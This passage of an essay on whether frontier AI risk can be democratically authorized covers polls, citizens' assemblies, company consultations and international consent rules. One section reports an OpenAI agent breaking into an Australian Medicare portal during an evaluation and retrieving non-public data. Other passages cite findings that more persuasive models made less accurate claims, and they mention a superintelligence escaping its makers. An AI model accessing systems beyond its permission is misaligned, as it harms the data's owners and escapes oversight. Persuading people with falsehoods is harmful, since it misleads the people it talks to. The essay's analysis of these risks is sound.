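| Mousicos on the registered voters, September 2026 | Supporting or opposing companies that build superintelligence | 58% |
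| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Several views of when to develop superhuman AI | 64% |
| Common Dreams on Data for Progress, September 2026 | Supporting or opposing the bill | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | Agreeing or disagreeing with a conditional prohibition | 69% |

The rows don't all describe the same policy, since a ban on superintelligence would restrict much less of today's industry than a ban on anything stronger than current systems. But much of the difference in support comes from whether people could choose something in between. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Someone who would choose slowing down may well support a pause if the poll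 offers nothing milder. In the 2025 poll, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause, so many people must have supported both.

Mentioning foreign rivals also affects the results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended two days later, 73 per cent thought safe and responsible development more important than staying ahead of the world, and 23 per cent thought the opposite. People can want both without contradiction, and only the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had to choose between them.

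Sponsors seem to influence results mainly by choosing which options people see. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition, and its polls show large majorities for one. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, the AI Policy Institute believes that "proactive government regulation" can make AI less destabilizing. The institute's poll shows more support for regulation than for either a ban or a free market. Neither sponsor had to cheat to get these results. The independent polls suggest that both are right about the direction of opinion, but that support for a ban is softer than the campaigners' figures imply. None of these polls found a majority who wanted the companies to carry on as they are.

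### Worrying about AI while using it

In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 85 per cent of all chatbot users in the survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. These figures come second-hand from an anonymous blog, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it were getting worse.

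One explanation is that the fear is shallow, since people who really expected machines to kill their children would surely do more than answer a survey. Pollsters have long known that some survey answers don't reflect real opinions. In an experiment published in 1980, the American political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

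People may use a product while wanting stricter rules for it. A driver can vote for a lower speed limit and still drive at the present one, because slowing down alone would make her late and hardly make the roads safer. People may also worry mostly about something other than the product itself. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own. So continued use, like paying for a subscription, doesn't show that people accept the danger, but it suggests that many want the technology to exist in some form.

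### What would "strong public buy-in" mean?

The institute published its poll alongside the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Statement would lift the ban only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would keep the technology safe and under control, and once the project also had "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Susan Rice, who advised President Obama on national security, and Steve Bannon, who advised Trump.

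Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says this is not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition but not the second. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe and the public still didn't want it, the prohibition would remain. The second condition therefore protects people's right to refuse as well as their safety, which makes it the closest thing in the debate to a demand for authorization.

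The Statement doesn't specify whose support would count, how much would be enough, or who would measure it. A text short enough for both Rice and Bannon to sign could hardly include such detail, but anyone who wrote it into law would have to. The 2025 poll gives a rough idea of how demanding the condition would be. If scientists did agree, and the 34 per cent who wanted proof of safety then supported development, they and the 16 per cent who already supported it would make up 50 per cent. Adding everyone in the ambiguous group would bring the total to 66 per cent. The 30 per cent who said "never" would presumably remain opposed. A majority would therefore be within reach, but support would fall just short of two-thirds even on these generous assumptions.

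Since wording can move support for a ban from 21 per cent to 69, a single poll should not be enough either way. It would be better to look for support that lasts a year or two under questions written by both defenders and critics of AI, with a middle option. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to count people with no opinion. The undecided third in the Reuters/Ipsos poll count in the companies' favour today, because development continues unless somebody stops it, but would in effect count against them under the Statement's prohibition.

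### Can an opinion authorize anything?

If 80 per cent of people told pollsters that they wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, this would be good evidence that a vote would go the same way, but it would not be a vote. Similarly, a man who tells a pollster that he would sell his house for £300,000 hasn't sold it, and a buyer who offered him that sum would have no claim to it. He was asked about his attitude, perhaps in the middle of thirty other questions, and could reasonably have given his answer less thought than he would give a contract.

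Polls also give nobody the power to refuse. After 69 per cent of likely voters agreed with a prohibition in February 2026, every company was as free to train new models as before. Sanders complained in September that the public had had "virtually no input into the AI revolution", and his complaint stands even though many polls had been taken.

Polls do better on equality. The American political scientist Sidney Verba argued in the 1990s that a good survey represents citizens more equally than most politics does, because pollsters seek out people who would never write to a senator or vote. This advantage weakens when the sample consists of people who signed up to answer surveys online. Polls also make people equal only as objects of measurement. People who weren't interviewed had no say, and even the 2,000 who answered did not decide anything.

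Ignorance is a further problem. When Politico's poll came out, the American news site Talking Points Memo warned in *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* against treating majority opinion about extinction as a good proxy for reality. The warning is right about the size of the risk, which no majority can settle. The public's values do count in deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for which benefits, but people can hardly apply their values well if they are badly mistaken about the danger. Respondents seem to recognize this. When the pollsters asked in 2025 who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were international scientific organizations and national regulators, with the companies fourth.

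An unfavourable poll may still matter more than a favourable one. If a patient misunderstands an operation, her consent to it is invalid, but the surgeon may not operate if she refuses. The burden of proof is on whoever claims to have permission, so people who withhold it don't have to prove that they are right. Polls can therefore undermine the claim that the public has quietly accepted frontier AI, even though they can't grant permission.

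This asymmetry holds only where nobody with authority has made a decision. When the British parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965, most people told pollsters that they wanted to keep it, but few would say that parliament lacked the authority to act. If Congress openly accepted the risk of frontier AI, a later poll showing public opposition would mean that the decision was unpopular, and perhaps that voters would reverse it, but would not make it void. A majority's refusal, unlike a patient's, could also deprive other people of a treatment they need, so defenders of AI can fairly ask that the public hear their case before a refusal becomes permanent.

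Some campaigners also read too much into the polls. The polls are strong evidence that Americans are not content with unregulated development, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse development under strict rules, since two-thirds of the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred mandatory standards to a ban.

### When the persuader wants the permission

Public opinion can change, and companies that want permission are entitled to argue for it. But these companies are also building unusually persuasive AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion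 than changed answers on a questionnaire.

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, published in *Science* in December 2025, suggests why this matters for permission. They had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People's agreement is more valid when they are persuaded by accurate arguments, which inform them, and less valid when they are persuaded by confident falsehoods.

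AI companies differ from advertisers, politicians and critics who use chatbots to change people's minds, because the companies own the assistants that hundreds of millions of people consult every week, often in private, where no opponent can hear the argument and reply. If the share of people who supported superintelligence rose from 16 to 70 per cent after several years of such conversations, it would be hard to know whether the public had learned something or the products had worn down its resistance. Outside testers could reduce the doubt by regularly asking the assistants about their makers' plans and publishing the answers. The polls of 2025 and 2026 will at least record what people thought beforehand.

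### Giving a few people time to think

People often answer ordinary opinion polls quickly and without knowing much about the subject. Citizens' assemblies try to correct this by giving a small group several days to consider a question.

1. *Random selection.* The organizers invite thousands of people at random, then choose from the volunteers a group that matches the population in age, sex, education and so on. For a British assembly on climate change in 2020, they sent 30,000 invitations, received fewer than 2,000 replies and chose about 110 members.
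2. *Briefing.* Members read balanced material and question experts who disagree.
3. *Discussion.* They talk in small groups with trained facilitators, who stop anyone from dominating.
4. *Vote.* They usually vote by secret ballot on recommendations, which they send to a government or parliament.

Deliberative polls, which the American political scientist James Fishkin developed, replace the last step with a questionnaire. Participants answer it before and after the discussion, so the organizers can measure how much people's opinions change once they know more.

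Random selection matters because interested people differ from everyone else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Such a survey can show how that audience reacts to arguments about extinction, but people who attend a book talk on the subject are not representative of Americans. Citizens' assemblies have a milder version of this problem, because most people ignore their invitations.

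The best-known success was in Ireland, where 99 citizens chosen to represent the electorate considered the country's near-total ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017. About 64 per cent of those voting recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, at least in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposals. The assembly helped the country make up its mind, but the electorate made the decision in a referendum in May 2018, when 66 per cent voted to remove the ban from the constitution.

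Philosophers disagree about whether an assembly could decide alone. Hélène Landemore argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that people chosen by lot can represent citizens at least as legitimately as elected politicians, since everyone has the same chance of selection. Cristina Lafont replies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that this asks everyone else to defer blindly. Members of an assembly may change their minds after hearing the evidence, but the rest of the country hasn't heard it and may still disagree. Nor did the rest of the country choose the members, and it can't vote them out. Lafont's objection seems stronger for a decision that exposes everyone to a chance of death, because people who disagreed with the assembly would still bear the risk.

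Governments have already used such methods for AI. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people to discuss online fraud, including advertisements that use AI to imitate celebrities. They strongly supported making platforms verify advertisers, and a law passed that July imposed such duties. The participants influenced policy, but on a problem that a government could fix and later revisit.

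### What the companies have asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let the public help write the principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly by having them judge their own answers against a written "constitution", and for this experiment the principles came from public opinion. About 1,000 American adults used an online platform called Polis to vote on proposed rules and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 each. The researchers turned the rules with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

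Roughly half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's principles was about as capable as the one trained on Anthropic's, and it showed less social bias on a standard test. The next year Anthropic added a principle from this exercise, about respecting disability rights, to its own constitution, so the consultation had some effect on a real product. But participants didn't discuss the rules with one another or hear from experts. The researchers also discarded rules on which participants disagreed, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. That may be sensible for a chatbot that has to serve everybody, but it wouldn't help with a question like extinction risk, where the disagreement itself is the difficulty.

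OpenAI's programme was broader. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways to set rules for AI, and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The funded teams tried video discussions, AI-assisted deliberation and other methods. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding for the time being. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, found that they mostly agreed with its published rules, and changed some of those they disagreed with. Meta has used a more thorough method. In 2023 it worked with Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford on a deliberative poll of about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants were willing to let chatbots remember past conversations and behave in humanlike ways, as long as users knew.

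Critics object that these exercises cover how AI should behave, but not whether anyone should build it or how dangerous it should be allowed to be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates developers' plans for managing severe risks, supports the objection. It gives one developer, whose risk categories match OpenAI's, zero per cent for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable levels of risk. If that developer is OpenAI, it has asked people around the world how a chatbot should behave without asking what chance of disaster they would accept.

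The companies have a reasonable defence for consulting the public only on how their chatbots behave. They control that behaviour, so they can act on what they hear. A public meeting run by OpenAI would be a strange place to decide whether OpenAI should exist, because OpenAI would choose the briefing, pay the facilitators and be free to ignore the verdict. This is a good reason to give that question to an independent body, but it also means that the companies cannot cite their consultations as evidence that the public has accepted the risk.

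Kevin Frazier, an American legal scholar, has proposed a deliberative council to bring the public into decisions about AI. Its authority would depend mainly on what happened if it refused a project. If the company could go ahead anyway, the council would only be advisory, however carefully its members had weighed the arguments. If the law made its refusal final, about a hundred people chosen by lot could stop a project that affects billions, and their approval would expose everyone else to its risks without a general vote. The Irish assembly avoided both problems because its recommendations went to parliament and then to the voters.

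## Can one country authorize a risk to the whole world?

The people who voted in Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum were mostly the people who would live under the new law. No electorate corresponds in this way to the people frontier AI puts at risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies, so the US Congress is the legislature best placed to permit or forbid their work. Americans are about 4 per cent of the people a global catastrophe, such as human extinction, would affect.

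Even if Congress held open hearings, the country fought an election over AI, and the new Congress voted to accept a stated level of risk that it could lower later, only Americans, including those on the losing side, would have had a vote. A farmer in Malawi would face the same chance of death as a voter in Ohio without having had any say in the decision.

### A breach in Australia

Australians were in a mild version of this position in 2026. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal evaluation when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September they emailed an address the responsible agency keeps for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime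 minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026), and an Australian committee has no practical way to summon an American who stays in the United States. Kwon said the company had waited to disclose the breach because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but now thought it better to inform people early. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).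 By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations around the world about incidents involving its agents.

The harm was slight, and OpenAI reported itself, apologized and offered to support compulsory reporting. But Australians depended on its willingness to report the incident. An angry voter in Perth could punish her own prime minister, who had not built the agent and didn't know about it, but she could not vote against anyone in Washington who might have regulated OpenAI. She also could not have avoided the risk by refusing to buy the agent, because it was never on sale.

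Australia has since tried to gain some control. The inquiry advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and to let companies train new models in Australia only if the country's security agencies get early access to them (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). In November the government announced compulsory safety standards and a new regulator. The committee suggested that the international network of AI safety institutes could check companies that train their models elsewhere (Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026)). These plans may work well for companies that want Australian customers. But the heaviest penalty a country of about 27 million people can impose is to close its market, which would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal.

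### Who should have a say?

The **all-affected principle** holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a very broad version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He starts from the puzzle that a people cannot vote on who belongs to it, since someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. Goodin thinks countries are a rough substitute for groups with shared interests. Because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until voters have made it, he concludes that the electorate should include everyone any possible decision might affect. In principle, this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

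If everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, a farmer in Malawi could be entitled to vote on the school budget in Ohio. Goodin treats this principle as an ideal, though many readers think such an absurd result refutes it. He considers what countries could do instead, such as limiting what they decide or compensating the outsiders they harm. The usual objection doesn't apply to frontier AI, because the farmer's interest in not dying is as large as anyone's. Goodin's alternatives don't work here either, because nobody could compensate the farmer after human extinction, and limiting what a country may decide would mean leaving this decision to someone else.

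The all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, also applies to decisions to slow AI down, so it doesn't favour AI's critics. A woman in Lagos with an untreatable cancer has a strong interest in whether Americans slow down, because AI might lead to a treatment, but she can't vote in American elections. If the principle is right, the United States should not decide alone to build superintelligence or to halt it.

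The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state owes democratic justification to everyone subject to its coercive power, a view often called the all-subjected principle. Armed guards at a border coerce migrants as well as citizens, so he concludes that a country may not set its border rules without giving outsiders a say. The principle seems to give the farmer no say, since Congress does not order him to do anything when it lets OpenAI train a model.

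In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over the objections of two Chinese ministries (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Oddly, Abizadeh's view might give a foreign engineer barred from using a chip a claim to be heard, but would give none to a foreigner whom America allows a company to endanger. Abizadeh could reply that he objects to coercion because it invades people's autonomy, and that a one-in-ten chance of death invades it more than a blocked computer account does. But if he includes grave dangers for this reason, his principle gives much the same answer about extinction as Goodin's.

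Other philosophers defend the national electorate. David Miller, in *Democracy's Domain* (2009), argues that democracy needs people who trust one another, share some sense of identity and expect to go on making decisions together. Voters will accept a defeat over taxes this year if they expect the same people to compromise with them next year, and they could not expect that if the electorate changed with every question. Sarah Song (2012) adds that states protect the rights on which voting depends and make clear which representatives answer to whom. Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), holds that citizens owe one another an equality they do not owe foreigners, because their state makes laws in their name and forces them to obey.

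These are good reasons not to give the farmer a vote in congressional elections, but poor reasons to let Congress give permission on his behalf. If Song is right that authority needs a clear link between representatives and the people they represent, Congress has no such link to Malawians. Nagel thinks that basic rights against violence hold between all people, whatever their citizenship, and Miller thinks that nations are responsible for the harm they do to others. So all three could accept that an American law binds Americans without changing whatever the companies owe to everyone else.

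Countries have always endangered foreigners without asking, as defenders of AI can fairly point out. The United States licenses airliners that fly over Mexico and power stations whose smoke drifts into Canada. If it needed the world's permission for these, the paralysis problem would return at the level of states. But this argument covers only the kind of risk that states tolerate from one another, and they have developed procedures for more serious ones.

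### How states permit one another's risks

An early international ruling on cross-border harm concerned a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms in Washington state. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible and ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another.

A closer parallel to AI is a 1973 case in which Australia asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. Australia argued, among other things, that depositing fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, even if the dose was small. France had an elected government, but nobody suggested that French voters could consent for Australians. The court told France to avoid tests that caused such fallout while the case was pending, but France carried on. In 1974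 France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, and the judges decided that they no longer had to rule.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who advise the United Nations, completed draft articles on preventing harm across borders. The articles cover lawful activities whose physical consequences might seriously harm another state, and explicitly include those with a low probability of disaster. Under the articles, the state where the activity takes place should take four steps.

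1. *Authorization.* It forbids the activity unless its own officials have approved it.
2. *Assessment.* Before deciding, officials study the harm that the activity could do abroad.
3. *Notification.* If they find a serious risk, they inform the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for a response.
4. *Consultation.* The states look for a solution that balances their interests fairly. If they fail, the first state may still go ahead, as long as it takes the others' interests into account.

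The United States would fail the first step because it doesn't require approval for training or releasing a model. If it did, it would have to notify every country, but the draft articles let a state withhold information that is vital to its security or involves industrial secrets. Those exceptions would cover much of what other countries need to know. The articles also leave out harms with no physical link, such as lost jobs. Most importantly, the last step leaves the decision to the state where the risk originates, so other countries can be heard but can't refuse. The articles never became a treaty. Even so, a rule that made the United States explain the danger and wait six months for replies would give the rest of the world much more than it has now.

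Some treaties do require consent. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, nobody may ship hazardous waste to a country until its government has agreed in writing. The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000, applies a similar rule to the first shipment of a genetically modified living organism intended for release into the environment. The importing government has 270 days to decide, and its silence doesn't count as consent. Frontier AI development, by contrast, goes ahead unless someone with the power to stop it objects.

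Both treaties depend on officials being able to stop a shipment at the border. A country can block a chatbot in much the same way, as Italy did with ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over data protection. But blocking an American model would not keep out a pathogen that someone designed with its help, or a superintelligence that escaped its makers. The United States also has not joined either treaty.

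Climate engineering is a better comparison, because reflective particles sprayed over one country would affect others. In 2009 Rayner and four other British-based academics drew up the Oxford Principles to govern such research. They want it regulated as a public good, with open publication, independent assessment, and rules in place before anyone uses the technology. Researchers should also notify and consult the people their work affects, and ideally obtain their prior informed consent. The principles allow for differences between techniques, since removing carbon dioxide inside one country concerns fewer people than spraying the upper atmosphere. But Wong observes that many writers on the subject demand consent and far fewer explain what they mean by it.

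Experience with climate engineering so far is not encouraging. *How Solar Geoengineering is Clouding Issues of Tribal Consent* (Beaumont, 2024) describes two balloons that released a little sulphur dioxide as they flew from Reno, Nevada, to northern California in February 2023. The amount was too small to affect the weather, and the dispute was about whether tribal governments had authority over the release. Mexico had already said that it would ban such experiments after a start-up launched similar balloons there without permission. A ban can stop launches from Mexican soil but not particles arriving from elsewhere. As of 2020, no international agreement governed the deployment of such technologies (Puno, 2020, *A Rights-Based Approach to Governance of Climate Geoengineering*).

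Another reason the Oxford Principles would fit AI badly is that they are based on the assumption that research is fairly safe and the great danger comes with use, so there is time to agree on rules in between. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was still in the company's testing programme, and testing a sufficiently capable model might itself cause a catastrophe.

### Can a government consent for its people?

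Suppose the United States asked every government in the world for consent, and all of them agreed. That would probably be enough legally, since a treaty binds a country whether or not its rulers were elected, but it is much less clear that it would be enough morally. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. If democratic authorization requires an equal say, almost six billion people have nobody who can authorize the risk on their behalf.

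Poor and unelected governments may also sell their consent. In 1988 foreign companies offered Guinea-Bissau, then a one-party state, about $600 million, several times what the country earned in a year, to take toxic waste. The government dropped the plan after protests. If it had signed, the companies would have had the written consent that the Basel Convention later required, but that consent would not have protected the villagers beside the dump.

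Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that state consent alone cannot make an international body legitimate, because so many states don't represent their people. They require the continuing consent of democratic states, along with conditions such as protecting basic rights and operating openly. This is more plausible than counting the consent of dictatorships. But it would still leave most of the people who bear the risk without a representative, and Denmark's approval is little evidence of what people in Vietnam would accept.

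An unelected government's refusal deserves more weight than its approval, because an unelected ruler has no standing to give up his subjects' protection, and refusing leaves them protected. In the same way, even a bad guardian may rightly keep a stranger from operating on a child. Refusal can still do harm if it keeps medicines from people who need them, and the ruler may refuse only because he fears what his subjects would do with a free source of information. But those are objections to what he decided, and whoever wants to impose the risk would still have to show that his people want it.

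Even an elected government represents its citizens only loosely on a question like this, since a minister could sign an AI agreement that nobody had mentioned during the campaign. Parliament could debate the agreement before ratifying it, but a citizen who was outvoted would still be treated as having agreed to it.

### Should every state have a veto?

A veto for each of the 193 members of the United Nations would be far more workable than one for each person, but it would have the same fault. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, could stop a project for everyone else on Earth, perhaps in exchange for money.

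Majority voting among states could let a small share of the world's people decide for everyone. A majority of the UN's members is 97 states, and the 97 smallest together have about 280 million people, fewer than the United States. Weighting votes by population would give China and India more than a third of the total.

| Who would decide | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|
| The 97 smallest members of the United Nations | 3% |
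| The United States | 4% |
| The United States and China | 21% |
| The five permanent members of the Security Council | 25% |
| The countries that V-Dem counts as democracies | 28% |
| China and India | 35% |

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that refusals should not all count equally. Critics of solar geoengineering insist that it must not go ahead without consent from states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak reply that others may override a refusal from the main contributors to the emissions that caused the climate crisis. This seems plausible, since a factory owner who has poisoned a village's well can hardly forbid the villagers to install a filter because its pump is noisy.

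Applied to AI, their argument mostly helps the companies' critics. Malawi has done nothing to create the danger, so its refusal keeps its full force. The United States and China have created most of it, so by the same reasoning they would be in a weak position to refuse a treaty that restrained them. Malawi's refusal would still stand even if a defender described AI as the remedy for other threats to humanity, as Aaronson does, and compared it to the filter. The refusals to discount would then be those of the countries behind the other threats, such as the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear warheads.

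The argument's weakness is that it judges people by their country. A child in Texas has emitted very little, and a cleaner in San Francisco has never trained a model. If each of them has a right not to be put at risk, nothing their government did can have cancelled that right.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice*, an essay on what poor countries might want, offers a different challenge to universal consent. It imagines a coalition that would cool the planet only if rich countries broke their promises and a majority of the participating states approved. The essay admits that this is fanciful, but it makes the serious point that requiring everyone's agreement lets countries that are comfortable with the status quo block change. People who expect AI to cure diseases of the poor could make the same objection to a veto for rich countries that already have good hospitals.

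The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a voting rule that falls between a veto for every country and a simple majority. When its parties want faster cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, they first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of them can impose the cuts on the rest, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Every UN member has accepted this rule by joining the Protocol. A version for AI might require majorities both among the countries that build frontier models and among those that don't, so that neither Tuvalu nor the United States could decide alone. However, the Protocol's rule is a precedent for tightening limits. If two-thirds of countries voted instead to allow a chance of extinction, the remaining third would be as exposed as everyone else.

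### What exists in December 2026

No international body can approve or forbid a frontier model. Few governments seemed to care until recently, but 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly's main annual meeting in 2026, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The United Nations has so far provided information and a place to talk. Its scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The panel also warned that governments that wait for firm evidence may act too late (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Days later, governments, companies, academics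 and campaigners met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lasted two days (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). Countries with no AI researchers can now read an assessment that the companies didn't write, which would help them if they were ever asked for their consent.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He leaves office at the end of December. The UN's envoy for technology said the framework would be a structure within which countries could build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* also reports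 his figures of about 500 teams for responding to computer incidents in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. A well-equipped government took almost a day and a half to notice an email about the Medicare portal, and a poorer one might not have noticed it at all.

Thirty-two states and the European Commission have backed a call by Finland and Norway to keep frontier models under control. French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a similar call from Paris, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). For countries without AI companies, setting conditions on market access is probably the best way to influence them, and it works better if many countries do it together. Such conditions give companies a commercial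 reason to comply but don't directly restrict their research.

Unlike these meetings, the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every state. In 2004 it required all countries to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, including countries that had no part in the decision. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the council on AI on 23 September 2026. But any of its five permanent members can block a resolution, and two of them are home to most frontier AI. President Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not allow it (News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). The United States can therefore block the only council that could order every country to limit the risk, and no country has a similar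 power to block the risk itself.

Trump is more willing to deal with China. In September the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on superintelligence (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its aims include sharing good practice in testing models, keeping human judgement in control, and having a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). According to the American treasury secretary, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

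The dialogue might do more for the farmer's safety than UN meetings, because these two governments can restrain the companies. But it does little to authorize a risk to the whole world. The two countries hold about a fifth of humanity, China doesn't hold competitive elections, and the agreement is about managing the danger between the two of them. The warning channel runs between Washington and Beijing, and an AI agent that broke into a computer in Canberra would not trigger it.

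When a CBS interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He would prefer some kind of broader, joint oversight by democratically elected governments, which he said would take years to establish. An essay on Obsolete, a site critical of the industry, points out that he has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. The essay also objects that a legitimate democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such a thing. Both points are fair, although a developer who believes that rivals will build it anyway has some reason to start with oversight. Joint oversight would be better than relying on the judgement of Anthropic or the White House. But it would represent at most the 28 per cent of people who live in democracies,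 and people in countries such as China and Vietnam would have no say.

Some campaigners want a treaty that forbids the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes one led by the United States and China. The institute has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from the treaty's authorities. Inspectors would monitor large stocks of AI chips, and the treaty would ban some research. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without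 enforcement elsewhere would fail within a couple of years. They expect most other countries to join willingly and propose sanctions against some that don't.

If Simmons is right, forbidding a grave danger needs less authorization than imposing one. But the treaty would also deprive people of benefits, including possible cures, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it carries some risk of helping authoritarian governments. Later changes to the treaty would raise an even larger problem of authority. Scher and colleagues want these changes to need the approval of as few parties as possible, so that the treaty can adapt quickly, and its governing council would start with just two members. Those members could raise the limits. If they judged superintelligence safe enough to build, two governments would be accepting whatever risk remained on behalf of everyone.

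A global citizens' assembly would not depend on governments to represent people. In 2021 a group of researchers and charities organized one on climate change, choosing 100 members by a lottery that roughly matched the world's population. The members met online and presented their declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. An assembly of the same size on AI would include about 18 Indians, 17 Chinese and four Americans, and this method is the closest anyone has come to giving people worldwide an equal voice. Members from some countries would need protection before they could speak freely, and 100 people cannot consent for eight billion. The assembly could refuse a risk on the world's behalf more credibly than it could accept one, but only if the American and Chinese governments had promised beforehand to enforce a refusal.

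## Could imposing the risk be permissible without authorization?

Companies are developing frontier AI even though no legislature has knowingly accepted the risk and no institution could accept it for the whole world. Their conduct could still be permissible, because people may sometimes harm or endanger others without asking. During a fire in San Francisco in December 1849, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop the flames from spreading. The owner sued, saying that he could otherwise have saved more of his goods, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 1853 that necessity justified the order.

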